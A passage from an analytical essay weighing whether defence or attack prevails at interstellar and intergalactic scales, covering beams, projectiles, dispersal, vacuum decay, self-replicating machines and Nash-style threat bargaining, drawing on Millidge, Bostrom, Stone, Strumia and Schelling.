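At ten million tonnes each, though, these habitats would together contain only about as much matter as five Jupiters, a tiny fraction of what their galaxy holds. A civilisation that turned nearly all of the Milky Way's ordinary matter into habitats would have about ten trillion times as many, and they would cover one part in 70,000 of the disc. The exchange ratio would rise to 0.00003, which still strongly favours the defender.

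So a galaxy-wide sweep is possible but extremely wasteful. The survivors could also replace habitats faster than the beam destroyed them, unless the damage came very quickly.

### Projectiles from another galaxy

A projectile can find a target that a laser would miss, because it gets a more up-to-date view as it approaches. Millidge expects it to choose its target within the last 10,000 to 100,000 years of its flight. A defender who sees the launch of a projectile travelling at 0.9c has almost 280,000 years of warning, slightly more than the 250,000 that Millidge and Wiblin give. A defender who misses the launch might still spot the projectile tens of thousands of years before it arrives, or only once it has entered the galaxy.

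The critique questions whether deflecting a projectile takes little energy, but its own estimate is less than a millionth of the energy the attacker used to launch it. The estimate is about 10<sup>20</sup> joules to give a million-tonne projectile one light-hour away a sideways velocity of 25 metres a second. Boiling material off the projectile's surface with a laser would probably take much less.

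The critique is right that dispersal doesn't get rid of waste heat. A spherical habitat with a cross-section of one square kilometre, kept at room temperature, gives off about 1.7 gigawatts. A projectile can home in on this heat, but the heat doesn't help aim a laser from Andromeda, because the habitat will have moved by the time the beam arrives. The cold backups are better hidden, because cooling an object to a tenth of its temperature in kelvin cuts the heat it gives off to one ten-thousandth.

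Destroying a single habitat takes a lot of energy compared with building one. If its material takes as much energy to make as steel, ten million tonnes of it takes 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules. One kilogram at 0.9c carries 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules, so the destruction ratio is about 0.6 if every shot hits. But a projectile that can detect its target and steer will surely weigh more than a kilogram. At one tonne, the ratio is about 580, and the defender could use the energy each projectile carries to build hundreds of new habitats, or many more decoys.

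However, a high destruction ratio may not stop an attacker with enough resources. Millidge says a galaxy could launch quintillions of projectiles. Launching a quintillion one-tonne projectiles, one for every habitat in the example, would take about 20 minutes of a 10<sup>35</sup>-watt supply and a little over 1 percent of the Moon's mass.

A defender can stop more projectiles if it starts earlier. Millidge thinks that lasers powered by a star could stop hundreds or thousands of projectiles a second. If a billion stars had such lasers, each stopping 1,000 a second, they could stop 0.4 percent of a quintillion projectiles in an hour and about 30 quintillion in a year.

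But lasers built around stars are fixed targets, which beams can destroy without warning. For this reason, Millidge proposes that the attacker time its beams and projectiles to arrive together. The defender would therefore have to keep many of its lasers on moving platforms, where they would probably be less powerful because they couldn't draw on a star. Millidge calls for redundant lasers but doesn't work out how many would survive the first strike, and the defence against projectiles depends on that number.

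### Slowing down in full view

Anyone who wants to take over a galaxy eventually has to stop there. The attacker can use lasers at home to accelerate its ships, but it has no friendly lasers at the other end to slow them down. A ship that brakes with a rocket from speed v, with exhaust at speed w, has to arrive with

M = ((c + v) / (c − v))<sup>c/2w</sup>

tonnes of ship and fuel for each tonne it wants to land. If w is a tenth of the speed of light, M is about 2.5 million at 0.9c and 243 at 0.5c. Wiblin says the equipment for slowing down is basically the same amount again as that for speeding up, but a ship that used its own engine for both would need 2.5 million times 2.5 million tonnes at the start.

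A ship could avoid carrying this fuel by using a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against the thin gas in space. The critique raises this objection, but Millidge had already considered it. He argues that the drag would heat the gas and make it glow in all directions. A rocket would be conspicuous too, since it has to point its exhaust at the defender to slow down, possibly for thousands of years.

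So invaders probably can't hide a large fleet, but the amount of fuel needed doesn't rule one out. Small probes would be harder to spot than large ships, and Millidge expects an attacker to send them only after beams and projectiles have damaged the defender's sensors. The probes could then build copies of themselves from local materials.

### When the sides aren't equal

According to the critique, Millidge's argument is circular because it assumes that both sides have equal resources. That seems unfair, since "defence-dominant" describes what happens when resources are equal. But real opponents may well be unequal, and how much this matters depends on the weapon. To stay as safe from a laser with 100 times the power, a habitat has to change its speed by ten times as much. That takes ten times the fuel, which is still only about 3 percent of the habitat's mass over a billion years against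 Andromeda. Defending against 100 times as many projectiles, however, takes roughly 100 times as many lasers. An attacker with 100 galaxies would therefore do better to use projectiles than lasers.

An unprepared defender is much easier to destroy. If most of a civilisation lives around stars, its enemy can aim at the stars and destroy much of it in the first strike. Dispersing after the first beam arrives would be too late for anyone it hits. A civilisation therefore has to accept the disadvantages of dispersal before it knows whether it has an enemy, and it is vulnerable until it has finished dispersing.

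However, an attacker can't be sure its victim is still unprepared. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* notes that humans went from hunting and gathering to launching probes into interstellar space in about 10,000 years. The delay between Andromeda and the Milky Way is 500 times as long.

Humans are about as unprepared for such an attack as a civilisation can be. Wiblin thinks the chance of one in the next 1,000 years is very low, because none has come in the past billion years. But if one had come, nobody would be here to notice, so the record may make the risk look lower than it is.

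Dispersal also helps much less against an enemy already inside the galaxy, which might be a surviving group of invaders or a faction of the defender's own people. Once the enemy has built lasers 10 light-years from a habitat, the power requirement in the table falls by a factor of more than 60 billion. Millidge mostly avoids the case of an internal faction by assuming that each civilisation stays unified.

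He also expects computer security to favour defenders at maturity, largely because breaking good encryption is much harder than using it. Sandberg disagrees about which threats matter most. He thinks an attacker who knows enough about a target can do great harm with little energy, and that computer viruses and very persuasive ideas might be the most dangerous weapons. Neither of them works this out in detail. Spreading habitats out won't protect them from any flaw in software they all run, and messages can reach habitats that projectiles can't.

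### When conquest would pay

A war for another galaxy could be worth the resources it used even with a small chance of success, which weakens the claim that it would use more than the galaxy was worth. Suppose the attacker uses everything its own galaxy produces for 100 million years and, if it wins, collects output at the same rate from the other galaxy for 10 billion years. Ignoring retaliation and damage to the conquered galaxy, the expected gain exceeds the resources used if the chance of winning is more than 1 percent. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends mainly on invaders having almost no chance of holding territory, because the energy the attack needs isn't enough to support it.

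Millidge notes that such a war would be visible from far away and might also provoke others to intervene. According to Dam, a witness who values the victim's survival may act against the attacker even if nobody has attacked the witness. But help could take millions of years to arrive.

### An attacker who wants only destruction

Someone who wants to destroy a civilisation doesn't need to land, and so doesn't need to brake. Sandberg's example is a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering. It might want to take resources away from a neighbour whose people suffer, even if the neighbour insists that their lives are good on balance. Millidge accepts that such an attacker might keep up a siege indefinitely, though he thinks it unlikely. Wiblin adds that the attacker might get what it wants with fewer resources by negotiating.

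Such an attacker could also do great harm without killing everyone. One percent of a billion billion habitats is ten million billion. If each had 1,000 residents, destroying that many would kill more than a billion times as many people as live on Earth today. The civilisation would survive and could probably replace the habitats, but it could restore the people only if it had good backups and the restored copies counted as the same people.

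So the evidence that such a civilisation is hard to wipe out is much stronger than the evidence that it is hard to hurt. Anything that can't move remains easy to destroy, and this could include what people value most. Sandberg notes that people keep Venice going at great expense because losing it would be a tragedy. People in a mature civilisation could feel the same way about the Earth, and building habitats elsewhere wouldn't protect the planet from a beam.

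### What the fog gives up

Dispersal has drawbacks even if nobody attacks, and one is a loss of energy. According to Sandberg, dropping matter into the disc around a rapidly spinning black hole could release up to 40 percent of the matter's mass as energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 percent, so a civilisation that relied on fusion might get less than a fiftieth as much energy from each kilogram.

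Millidge suggests using the black hole at the galaxy's centre as a power station and beaming the energy to the habitats. The power station would still be a fixed target, so the civilisation would have to be able to live without it. He also suggests putting important structures in the black hole's shadow. The critique's objection that gravity bends light around the hole and focuses it is correct. Light that passes the hole at ten times its radius crosses the centre line about 50 radii behind it, so only a small region close to the hole would be dark, and a shelter in the wrong place would receive a concentrated beam.

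Dispersal also slows communication. A billion billion habitats spread evenly through a disc 1,000 light-years thick would be about a week apart at the speed of light, so a reply from the nearest neighbour would take about two weeks. If the civilisation used nearly all the galaxy's matter, its habitats would be about half a light-minute apart, but signals would still take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

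Millidge thinks the loss would be worst for very large minds, which have to be compact so that their parts can communicate quickly. A digital mind thinking a million times faster than a human would experience a two-week wait as about 40,000 years. For people living at ordinary speed, much would depend on the size of their habitat. One with a million residents could have friendships, theatres and a university, and might not feel lonelier than a medium-sized city today.

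People in widely dispersed habitats couldn't easily move between them or work closely with people elsewhere. Sandberg points out that cities often recover from disasters because people want to be where others already are, and trade gives newcomers more reason to come. A dispersed civilisation would lose much of the benefit of living close together. Nobody has put a value on these losses, so it isn't clear that a civilisation that cared about more than survival would accept them to guard against an attack that might never come. It might compromise by dispersing only enough people and equipment to rebuild if it lost everything else.

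### Keeping the first share

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, whoever owns them at the start, such as the first group to settle them, could keep them indefinitely. Owners might trade some or give them away, but the final division would still depend heavily on the initial one.

The rule for the first division would then matter enormously. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest then. A principled procedure could also go badly if its principles were wrong. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress, since minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output might be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to all the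 other galaxies they could reach.

The logic is sound if the condition holds, but the condition is about star systems, while Millidge's strongest argument is about galaxies. Between neighbouring stars, he finds only a small advantage for defence, and Sandberg thinks the balance is unclear. The owner of a star system also can't easily dodge an attack, because it wants to keep the star. An attacker that can't capture a star system might still be able to ruin it. The first division of galaxies therefore seems much more likely to last than the first division of the stars within a galaxy.

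Sandberg expects Andromeda to reach the Milky Way in about five billion years, so the distance that protects the defender in Millidge's example will eventually disappear. But more distant galaxies are moving away, and Sandberg says that in a few hundred billion years nobody will be able to reach other galaxy clusters, so an owner who held out that long would face no outside rivals.

Lasting ownership also doesn't guarantee that the owners' values last. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, asked whether long-lived groups with conflicting values might keep fighting, so that natural selection continued among them. The reader added that some owners may want to create beings unlike themselves, perhaps with different values. Strong defence would limit selection through conquest, but it wouldn't stop the owners of a galaxy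 from changing their minds or being overthrown by their own people. MacAskill relies on other technologies to prevent such changes, including indefinite lifespans and AI systems that enforce a constitution.

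## Weapons with no known defence

Lasers and projectiles work poorly against a dispersed civilisation because each shot destroys only what it hits. Dispersal would not protect against a weapon that kept spreading after its release. Defence also becomes much harder if a weapon is so easy to make that millions of people could have it. Nobody has built either kind of weapon, and the case for worrying about them depends on how many people might use one and on unsettled physics.

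### Glass, metal and a battery

A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the bomb. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The first government to learn of this couldn't have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too, and the government couldn't have confiscated all the glass. Bostrom expects individuals would have destroyed many cities, some for revenge or money and some to see what would happen.

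His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and at cooperation between states. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

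The argument depends on only a few people being willing to attack. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each tried once and the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight would still succeed. The world could survive the loss of eight cities, but perhaps not eight releases of a disease that could each kill billions. For a 99 percent chance that nobody succeeds, the police could miss no more than one attempt in 800,000.

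The danger depends on how much damage each successful attack does, as well as on how easy the weapon is to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

He also doubts that reducing would-be attackers would help much, because nobody knows in advance how many it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. If the number needed could be anywhere within a range of three to six factors of ten, with each factor equally likely, halving the number of attackers lowers the risk by only about 5 to 10 percent.

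Bostrom would prefer protective inventions to arrive before dangerous ones, but if no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable even at technological maturity unless somebody can stop nearly every attacker before they act. To show how that might be done, he imagines everyone wearing a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, with software watching for suspicious behaviour. He accepts that such a system could make tyranny more likely, and doesn't claim that it would be worth having.

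### From jet aircraft to the end of the world

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, thinks technology is heading towards a weapon with no known defence. New technologies tend to do more at a lower cost, and people can use nearly all of them to do harm. Terrorists, for example, have used passenger jets to kill thousands. Huemer argues that if this continues for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply, and somebody among 8 billion people will do it almost at once.

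Huemer doesn't expect defences to solve the problem, partly because nobody can foresee every threat and partly because he thinks destroying is cheaper than protecting. His evidence is a Cold War exchange in which Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Soviets that America would answer a missile shield by building more missiles, which cost less than the defences needed to stop them.

That is an exchange ratio above 1 for one kind of weapon, and it doesn't generalise. Encryption, for example, strongly favours the defender. The trend in Huemer's argument also doesn't establish his conclusion, because weapons could become cheaper and more powerful for centuries without any of them letting one person kill everybody.

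In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common warning that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs, computer hacking and so on. He hasn't seen a data series that shows this trend for any of these. He also worries that policies designed around extreme and very unlikely cases will turn out badly. The lack of a trend is good evidence against a steady move towards disaster, but much weaker evidence against a sudden discovery like Bostrom's easy bomb, which wouldn't have shown up in any data before 1933.

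One of Huemer's readers suggested that the damage one person can do might not grow relative to the size of civilisation. A prehistoric killer could murder a few members of a small tribe, while a modern terrorist can kill thousands out of billions. By the time somebody could destroy a planet, people might live on many planets. Huemer agrees that a civilisation spread over several planets would be very hard to wipe out, but thinks people are much closer to building world-destroying weapons than to settling other worlds.

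### A hundred billion chances

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that settling other worlds could make humanity less safe. Each new settlement is a backup against an asteroid strike, but also another place where somebody could release a weapon that destroys the whole galaxy. His candidates include self-replicating machines, vacuum decay, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. He guesses that his list contains fewer than half of the real dangers.

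His argument is cumulative. If q is the chance that one independent star system releases such a weapon in a century, and n is the number of systems multiplied by the number of centuries, the chance of at least one release is

p = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

With 100 billion settled systems, n grows by 100 billion every century.

| q, per system per century | Chance within 100 years | Within 10,000 years | Within a million years |
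|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-12</sup> | 9.5 percent | 99.995 percent | practically certain |
| 10<sup>-14</sup> | 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent | 99.995 percent |
| 10<sup>-16</sup> | 0.001 percent | 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent |

The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment on Stone's essay, uses a simple model to weigh the extra backups against the extra danger. In each century, every planet has a 10 percent chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others too. The survivors can resettle any planet that is lost. With N planets, the risk of losing everything in a century is about

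0.1<sup>N</sup> + N/1,000,000

as long as N is small. One planet has a risk of 10 percent, two have 1 percent, and six have only about 7 in a million, which is the lowest possible. After that the risk rises, and with a million planets it's 63 percent. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the risk will fall and then rise under a wide range of assumptions.

The model applies only to weapons that nobody can stop. Stone thinks such weapons will exist at the limits of technology, and points out that a nuclear war could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to build. But that example compares destroying with building, so it gives no reason to think the best possible weapon beats the best possible defence.

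### When many chances don't add up

If physics rules the weapon out, q is exactly zero, however many star systems there are. Uncertainty about the physics also shouldn't be averaged into q. Suppose there's a 90 percent chance that a weapon is impossible, and a 10 percent chance that it's possible and each system has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a century. The average q is 10<sup>-10</sup>, and for 100 billion systems the formula then gives a 99.995 percent chance that at least one uses the weapon in that century. The right answer is 10 percent, because the weapon is possible either for everyone or for no one.

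Stone's claim that disaster is nearly certain therefore holds only if at least one such weapon is possible. In a sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, he says his estimate of the chance that these dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent.

The chance can also shrink over time. If a civilisation faces a 1 percent risk in its first century and cuts the risk by a tenth every century after that, its total risk over all time is about 10 percent. But a growing civilisation has to cut the risk from each system faster than it adds systems. To keep the total risk from 100 billion systems at 1 percent a century, the risk from each system can be no more than one in ten trillion a century.

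The formula also assumes that systems act independently. If every system ran the same software and always made the same choice, the chance that any of them released the weapon would be q, however many there were. Real systems would fall between full independence and identical choices, because a shared rule doesn't prevent local accidents or rebellions. Ord points out that people under one government aren't fully independent either, so doubling a system's population need not double its risk.

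Another of Stone's readers proposed sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop anyone who tries to build such a weapon. Ord suggests settling most systems only with robots, or with people who live in virtual worlds and can't affect anything outside. Stone adds in the sequel that advanced civilisations might converge on the same moral views, though they would only need to agree not to risk destroying the galaxy. This would help a great deal against deliberate attacks, but less against those with the motive Stone considers most likely, a belief, perhaps sincere, that the galaxy contains so much suffering that it should end.

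### Machines that copy themselves

A self-replicating machine could cross to another star, build copies of itself from local material, and send them on. The science fiction writer Charles Stross, whom Stone quotes, argues that one civilisation could ruin the galaxy for everyone by launching just one such machine. The machine and its copies would build powerful lasers and fire at any planet that showed signs of technology.

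The attacker pays for very little of this. Thirty-seven doublings turn one machine into 137 billion, more than one for each of the 100 billion systems in Ord's example. Nearly all the material for the attack comes from the places it reaches, as with the fires in Tokyo, so the destruction ratio could be close to zero.

But unlike a fire, the machines have to mine and manufacture everything they use, and a defender may already control the material. Suppose a 1,000-tonne intruder enters a star system and doubles its mass every year, while the defender's industry there has a mass of 10<sup>15</sup> tonnes. The intruder would need 40 years to catch up. After 20 years it would have about a billion tonnes, a millionth of the defender's mass. If its material takes as much energy to make as steel, doubling again over the next year would use more than 600 gigawatts, and the machines would have to get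 rid of the heat. A civilisation that watched its own system carefully would have a good chance of noticing.

The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden makes a similar point in reply to Stone. Stross's scenario is about killing civilisations before they develop advanced technology, and Finnveden thinks an advanced civilisation could probably find hostile machines and destroy them before they became too strong. In the sequel, Stone accepts that such machines may be easy to defend against, unless somebody releases them in uninhabited space and they have time to grow.

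That exception matters because machines that had already taken over a thousand empty systems could attack the next one with far more than a thousand tonnes. The defender would then face the ordinary problem of an enemy with more resources. It could avoid this by first putting its own machines in the empty systems to keep watch, which would take the same technology and similarly few resources to start. So self-replication gives a large advantage to whichever side, attacker or defender, gets there first. On present evidence, these machines are a serious danger to a planet like the Earth, but there is probably a defence against them.

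### A bubble that grows by itself

Vacuum decay is harder to dismiss. Physicists describe empty space as the lowest-energy state of fields that exist everywhere, but the present state may be only a local low point, like a hollow halfway down a hillside. It would then be metastable, meaning it could last a very long time but isn't the most stable state. If a small region dropped to a lower-energy state, it could grow into a bubble that destroyed everything it reached.

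Most small bubbles would collapse, for the same reason that tiny gas bubbles in a fizzy drink dissolve again. The surface of the bubble costs energy and the volume releases it. If the surface costs σ per unit of area and the inside releases ε per unit of volume, the energy of a bubble of radius R is

E = 4πR²σ − <sup>4</sup>/<sub>3</sub>πR³ε

For small R the surface term is larger, and a bubble can lower its energy by shrinking. Beyond R = 2σ/ε it lowers its energy by growing. Somebody who wanted to start the process would have to supply the energy at that peak,

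E = 16πσ³ / 3ε²

and the bubble would do the rest. A bubble could also appear by chance through quantum tunnelling, but it would have to start larger, at R = 3σ/ε, where its total energy is zero. Calculations suggest that this is extremely unlikely even over billions of years.

The bubble's wall would speed up to nearly the speed of light, so any warning would arrive only just before it. Atoms as people know them couldn't exist inside. According to *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay, the inside would probably collapse under its own gravity, as the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia showed in 1980. No backup within the bubble's reach would survive, and shields and dispersal within a galaxy would be useless. Whoever created the bubble would die first, so others might not believe a threat to create one.

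The physicist Lev Okun, in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, recalls shivering when he first thought a particle collider might start a bubble. He reassured himself that every possible collision had already happened in the early universe. When he told the physicist Andrei Sakharov about the bubble, Sakharov answered, "Such theoretical work should be forbidden".

### Twenty physicists

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 researchers about vacuum decay, and 20 replied. Their average estimates were a 45.6 percent chance that the vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8 percent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay.

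The physicists' answers were too spread out for either average to represent them. On the first question, six answered 50 percent, often to mean that nobody can know. Seven answered between 70 and 95 percent, because the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, predicts a metastable vacuum. The other seven answered 10 percent or less, and many of them doubted that the Standard Model still holds at such high energies.

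The second question split them even more sharply. Eleven answered zero and five answered between 90 and 100 percent. Stone and colleagues mention only two answers in between, one of 10 percent and one of 50. The figures also contain a mistake, because even if the remaining two physicists both answered zero, the average would be at least 25.5 percent, not the reported 18.8.

The survey's averages are less useful than its arguments, partly because some physicists declined to take part for fear that newspapers would use the results to attack present-day colliders. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some who did reply to give lower answers.

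Those who answered 90 percent or more reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden had already objected to this reasoning when Stone used it. A state can be consistent with the laws of physics even if there is no way to reach it. For example, general relativity describes what a black hole of 10<sup>100</sup> kilograms would do, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms.

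Several of those who answered zero reasoned, as Okun had, that everything must already have happened in nature. This argument works well for colliders. The most energetic cosmic ray ever detected would have hit a stationary proton with about 50 times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, and similar collisions have happened many times without ending the world. But Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, finds that many particles have probably never collided naturally at one point at extremely high energies. The absence of a disaster is therefore little evidence that it would be safe to arrange such a collision deliberately.

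### Five hundred joules

Strumia calculates what such an arrangement would require, using the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. If the vacuum is metastable in the way the Standard Model suggests, starting a bubble takes about 500 joules, half the energy needed to warm a cup of water by one degree. Measured by energy, the destruction ratio of everything the bubble could reach would be practically zero.

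But the energy has to be in a region billions of times narrower than a proton, in the form of at least about 1,000 Higgs particles acting together as a single wave. Each Higgs particle would carry roughly 70,000 times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. Smashing a few particles together almost never produces this state, however much energy they have. The chance falls roughly as e<sup>-N</sup>, where N is the number of Higgs particles needed. If N is 1,000, the chance is about one in 10<sup>434</sup>.

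With a chance that small, even Stone's cumulative argument fails. If 100 billion star systems each made 10<sup>20</sup> collisions a second for 10 billion years, there would be about 3 × 10<sup>48</sup> collisions, and the chance that any of them started a bubble would still be less than one in 10<sup>385</sup>.

The chance that the calculation is wrong is far greater than one in 10<sup>385</sup>. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists expected 6 megatons, and at most 8, but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute. But a mistake about the vacuum would apply to every star system at once, so its probability should be counted once, as part of the chance that the weapon is possible at all, rather than multiplied by the 100 billion systems.

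Strumia speculates that a futuristic collider might create the required wave directly. *Destroying the universe* casts doubt on this. Higgs particles decay almost immediately, so the collider would have to make all of them in place, moving inwards in step from every side. Ordinary collisions would produce them at random, along with so much debris that it would probably spoil the wave. A very hot region would have plenty of energy but almost no chance of forming the right pattern.

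So the energy in the bubble is a poor guide to how hard the bubble would be to make, just as the energy needed to store a book is a poor guide to how hard the book was to write. Almost any strong disturbance will destroy most things, but destroying the vacuum requires one exact arrangement among countless others that would do nothing. The attacker, like a builder, would have to produce that specific arrangement.

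The essay also discusses tiny black holes, which might act like the specks of dust that help bubbles form in a drink. Physicists disagree about whether this would work. Making one by colliding two particles could take an accelerator nearly as long as the Milky Way's radius with existing methods. Stronger electric fields might make it much shorter, if anyone could produce them.

| Route | Chance that the vacuum is metastable in this way | Chance that somebody could trigger it, if so | Combined |
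|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs field, by an engineered wave or a black hole | 70 percent | about 15 percent | about 10 percent |
| Unknown physics of quantum gravity | 80 percent | 20 percent | 16 percent |

Together, the author's estimates give about a 25 percent chance that an advanced civilisation could do it by one route or the other. The second row is mostly guesswork because nobody has a tested theory of quantum gravity. It also accounts for more than half of the total, so better measurements of known particles would settle only part of the question.

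The size of the equipment matters for prevention. Stone's sequel considers limiting how much energy and matter any one civilisation may own, with an enforcer to destroy those that exceed the limit. Such a limit would be useless if the weapon needed only the 500 joules. If it also needs an accelerator that crosses much of a galaxy, neighbours would have a long time to notice the construction. But an enforcer powerful enough to stop everyone else could build the accelerator too.

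### Outrunning the bubble

Even this weapon couldn't destroy everything. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light leaving a galaxy today will never reach the most distant ones. A bubble can't travel faster than light, so it won't reach them either.

Settlers who are already moving away might also escape, but only the expansion of space can put them permanently out of reach. One of Stone's readers, Jelle Donders, suggested that two probes flying in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would be safe from anything that happened to the other. Another, Dan Keys, replied that speeds close to that of light don't simply add up. Two probes that each leave home at 0.7c move apart at about 0.94c, so a signal or a bubble can still pass between them.

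The author of *Destroying the universe* models what would survive. Settlers spread out from one galaxy at the speed of light, and some of the galaxies they settle start a bubble as soon as they arrive. Distances are measured so that the furthest place the settlers can ever reach is at 1. A bubble that starts at distance x can then travel a further 1 − x before expansion puts everything else out of its reach. If there are K bubbles on average, a galaxy at distance y escapes all of them with probability

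e<sup>−K(1 − y²)/8</sup>

With 100 bubbles, the home galaxy (y = 0) has about a four-in-a-million chance of escaping all of them. A galaxy 99 percent of the way to the limit has a 78 percent chance, because few bubbles can start close enough to reach it.

| Average number of bubbles | Share of settled galaxies that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 10 | 64 percent |
| 100 | 11 percent |
| 1,000 | 1.2 percent |

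Real settlers would travel more slowly than light, which gives the bubbles a chance to catch up. On the other hand, a newly settled galaxy would probably need some time before it could start one. If that delay is t, and T is the roughly 14 billion years over which expansion carries galaxies apart, settlers moving at speed v stay ahead when

v/c > e<sup>−t/T</sup>

With a delay of a million years, the settlers must average 99.993 percent of the speed of light, including any stops to build new ships. With a delay of 100 million years, 99.3 percent is enough. If they are slower, bubbles can overtake even the outermost settlers, and the share that survives falls much faster as the number of bubbles grows.

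The wall might not move at quite the speed of light either. *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025) notes that surrounding plasma and matter could slow it down. That would help the settlers, though the effect may be small between galaxies because there is so little matter there.

The expansion of the universe also limits how many neighbours a civilisation has to worry about. Once expansion has cut off the Milky Way and its nearby galaxies from the rest of the universe, a bubble that started elsewhere could never reach them, but one that started inside the group would still destroy the whole group.

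## How cheap destruction becomes leverage, and what defence can cap

Most people who could destroy something would gain little from destroying it, but could gain a lot by threatening an owner who would pay to prevent it. Leverage is what a threatener can gain in a bargain by being able to carry out the threat. The cost of destruction can therefore affect who gets what even if nobody destroys anything.

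The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the familiar observation that destroying is easier than creating. But the preface, reprinted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), is mainly about what people can get by threatening to destroy.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's first chapter, Schelling distinguishes the power to take from the power to hurt, which he calls "bargaining power." An army that takes a town has to overcome its defenders, but it gains the town. Shelling the town to cause misery gains the army nothing directly, and helps the army only if somebody gives way to make the shelling stop.

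Unlike force, which works by being used, a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards because the threat of violence was enough to make the Danes submit. The victim must also be able to avoid the harm by complying, since someone who expects to die either way has no reason to give in. And the threatener must want the concession more than the harm, so an attacker who wants destruction for its own sake is hard to stop with concessions.

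### Alice's button

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and how to prevent them, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about money. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000. If Bob is sure that she will press it unless he pays, paying leaves him $9,000 better off than refusing. But he would also be better off paying any other amount below $10,000, so something else has to determine the price.

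In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), the mathematician John Nash extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cases where the players choose their threats. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) describes his method in two stages. First, each player declares what they will do if talks fail, which determines what each would be left with. Then the players choose whatever gives them the most money in total and split the gain over that fallback equally.

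If talks fail, Alice has $9,500 and Bob has nothing. If they agree, they have $20,000 between them, which is $10,500 more. Each gets half of that improvement, or $5,250, so Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250.

In general, if s is the most the two can have in total, and failed talks would leave Alice with a and Bob with b, Alice gets

a + (s − a − b)/2 = s/2 + (a − b)/2

So Alice looks for the threat that makes a − b as large as possible, and Bob for the one that makes it as small as possible. Her button raises a − b by the damage to Bob, D, minus the cost to her, c. Her gain is therefore

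(D − c)/2

which is $4,750 here. A threat gains her nothing in this model unless it would hurt Bob more than it hurts her.

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that when two players can pay each other money, all the major theories of bargaining with variable threats give the same answer. This doesn't prove that real people bargain this way. The main limits, listed in Kalai and Kalai (2011), *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, are that the players need binding agreements and side payments, and must be risk-neutral.

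Their own example has two hot-dog vendors, who can each work at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. If they choose the same place, they split the customers evenly. The first vendor earns $3 a customer and the second $1, so they earn the most in total, $680, when the first takes the beach and the second takes the airport. If talks fail, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The first vendor therefore gets 680/2 + (300 − 100)/2 = $440 and the second gets $240. Since the second earns only $80 at the airport, the first pays them $160 a day to stay there. Most people would call this a business deal, but the arithmetic is the same as for Alice's button.

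### A cheaper button and a second button

If pressing the button cost Alice $5 instead of $500, her gain would be $4,997.50, so making destruction a hundred times cheaper adds less than $250. Once a threat is cheap to carry out, Alice's gain depends far more on the damage it can do than on its cost, and can never exceed half of that damage.

Bob can reduce Alice's gain by lowering the damage, D, or raising her cost, c. If he puts $8,000 in a vault that the button can't reach, D falls to $2,000 and her gain to $750. If he instead divides his money among ten accounts and she has to pay $500 to destroy each, c rises to $5,000 and her gain falls to $2,500. With twenty accounts she gains nothing, although she could still destroy all his money. Keeping copies also lowers D, because D counts only what Bob would lose.

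Giving Bob an equal button also removes Alice's gain. He can then make the same threat against her, so a − b returns to zero and each keeps $10,000. But if talks fail and both press, each loses everything and owes $500. Schelling points out that opposing strengths can cancel each other, but one side's pain does little to reduce the other's.

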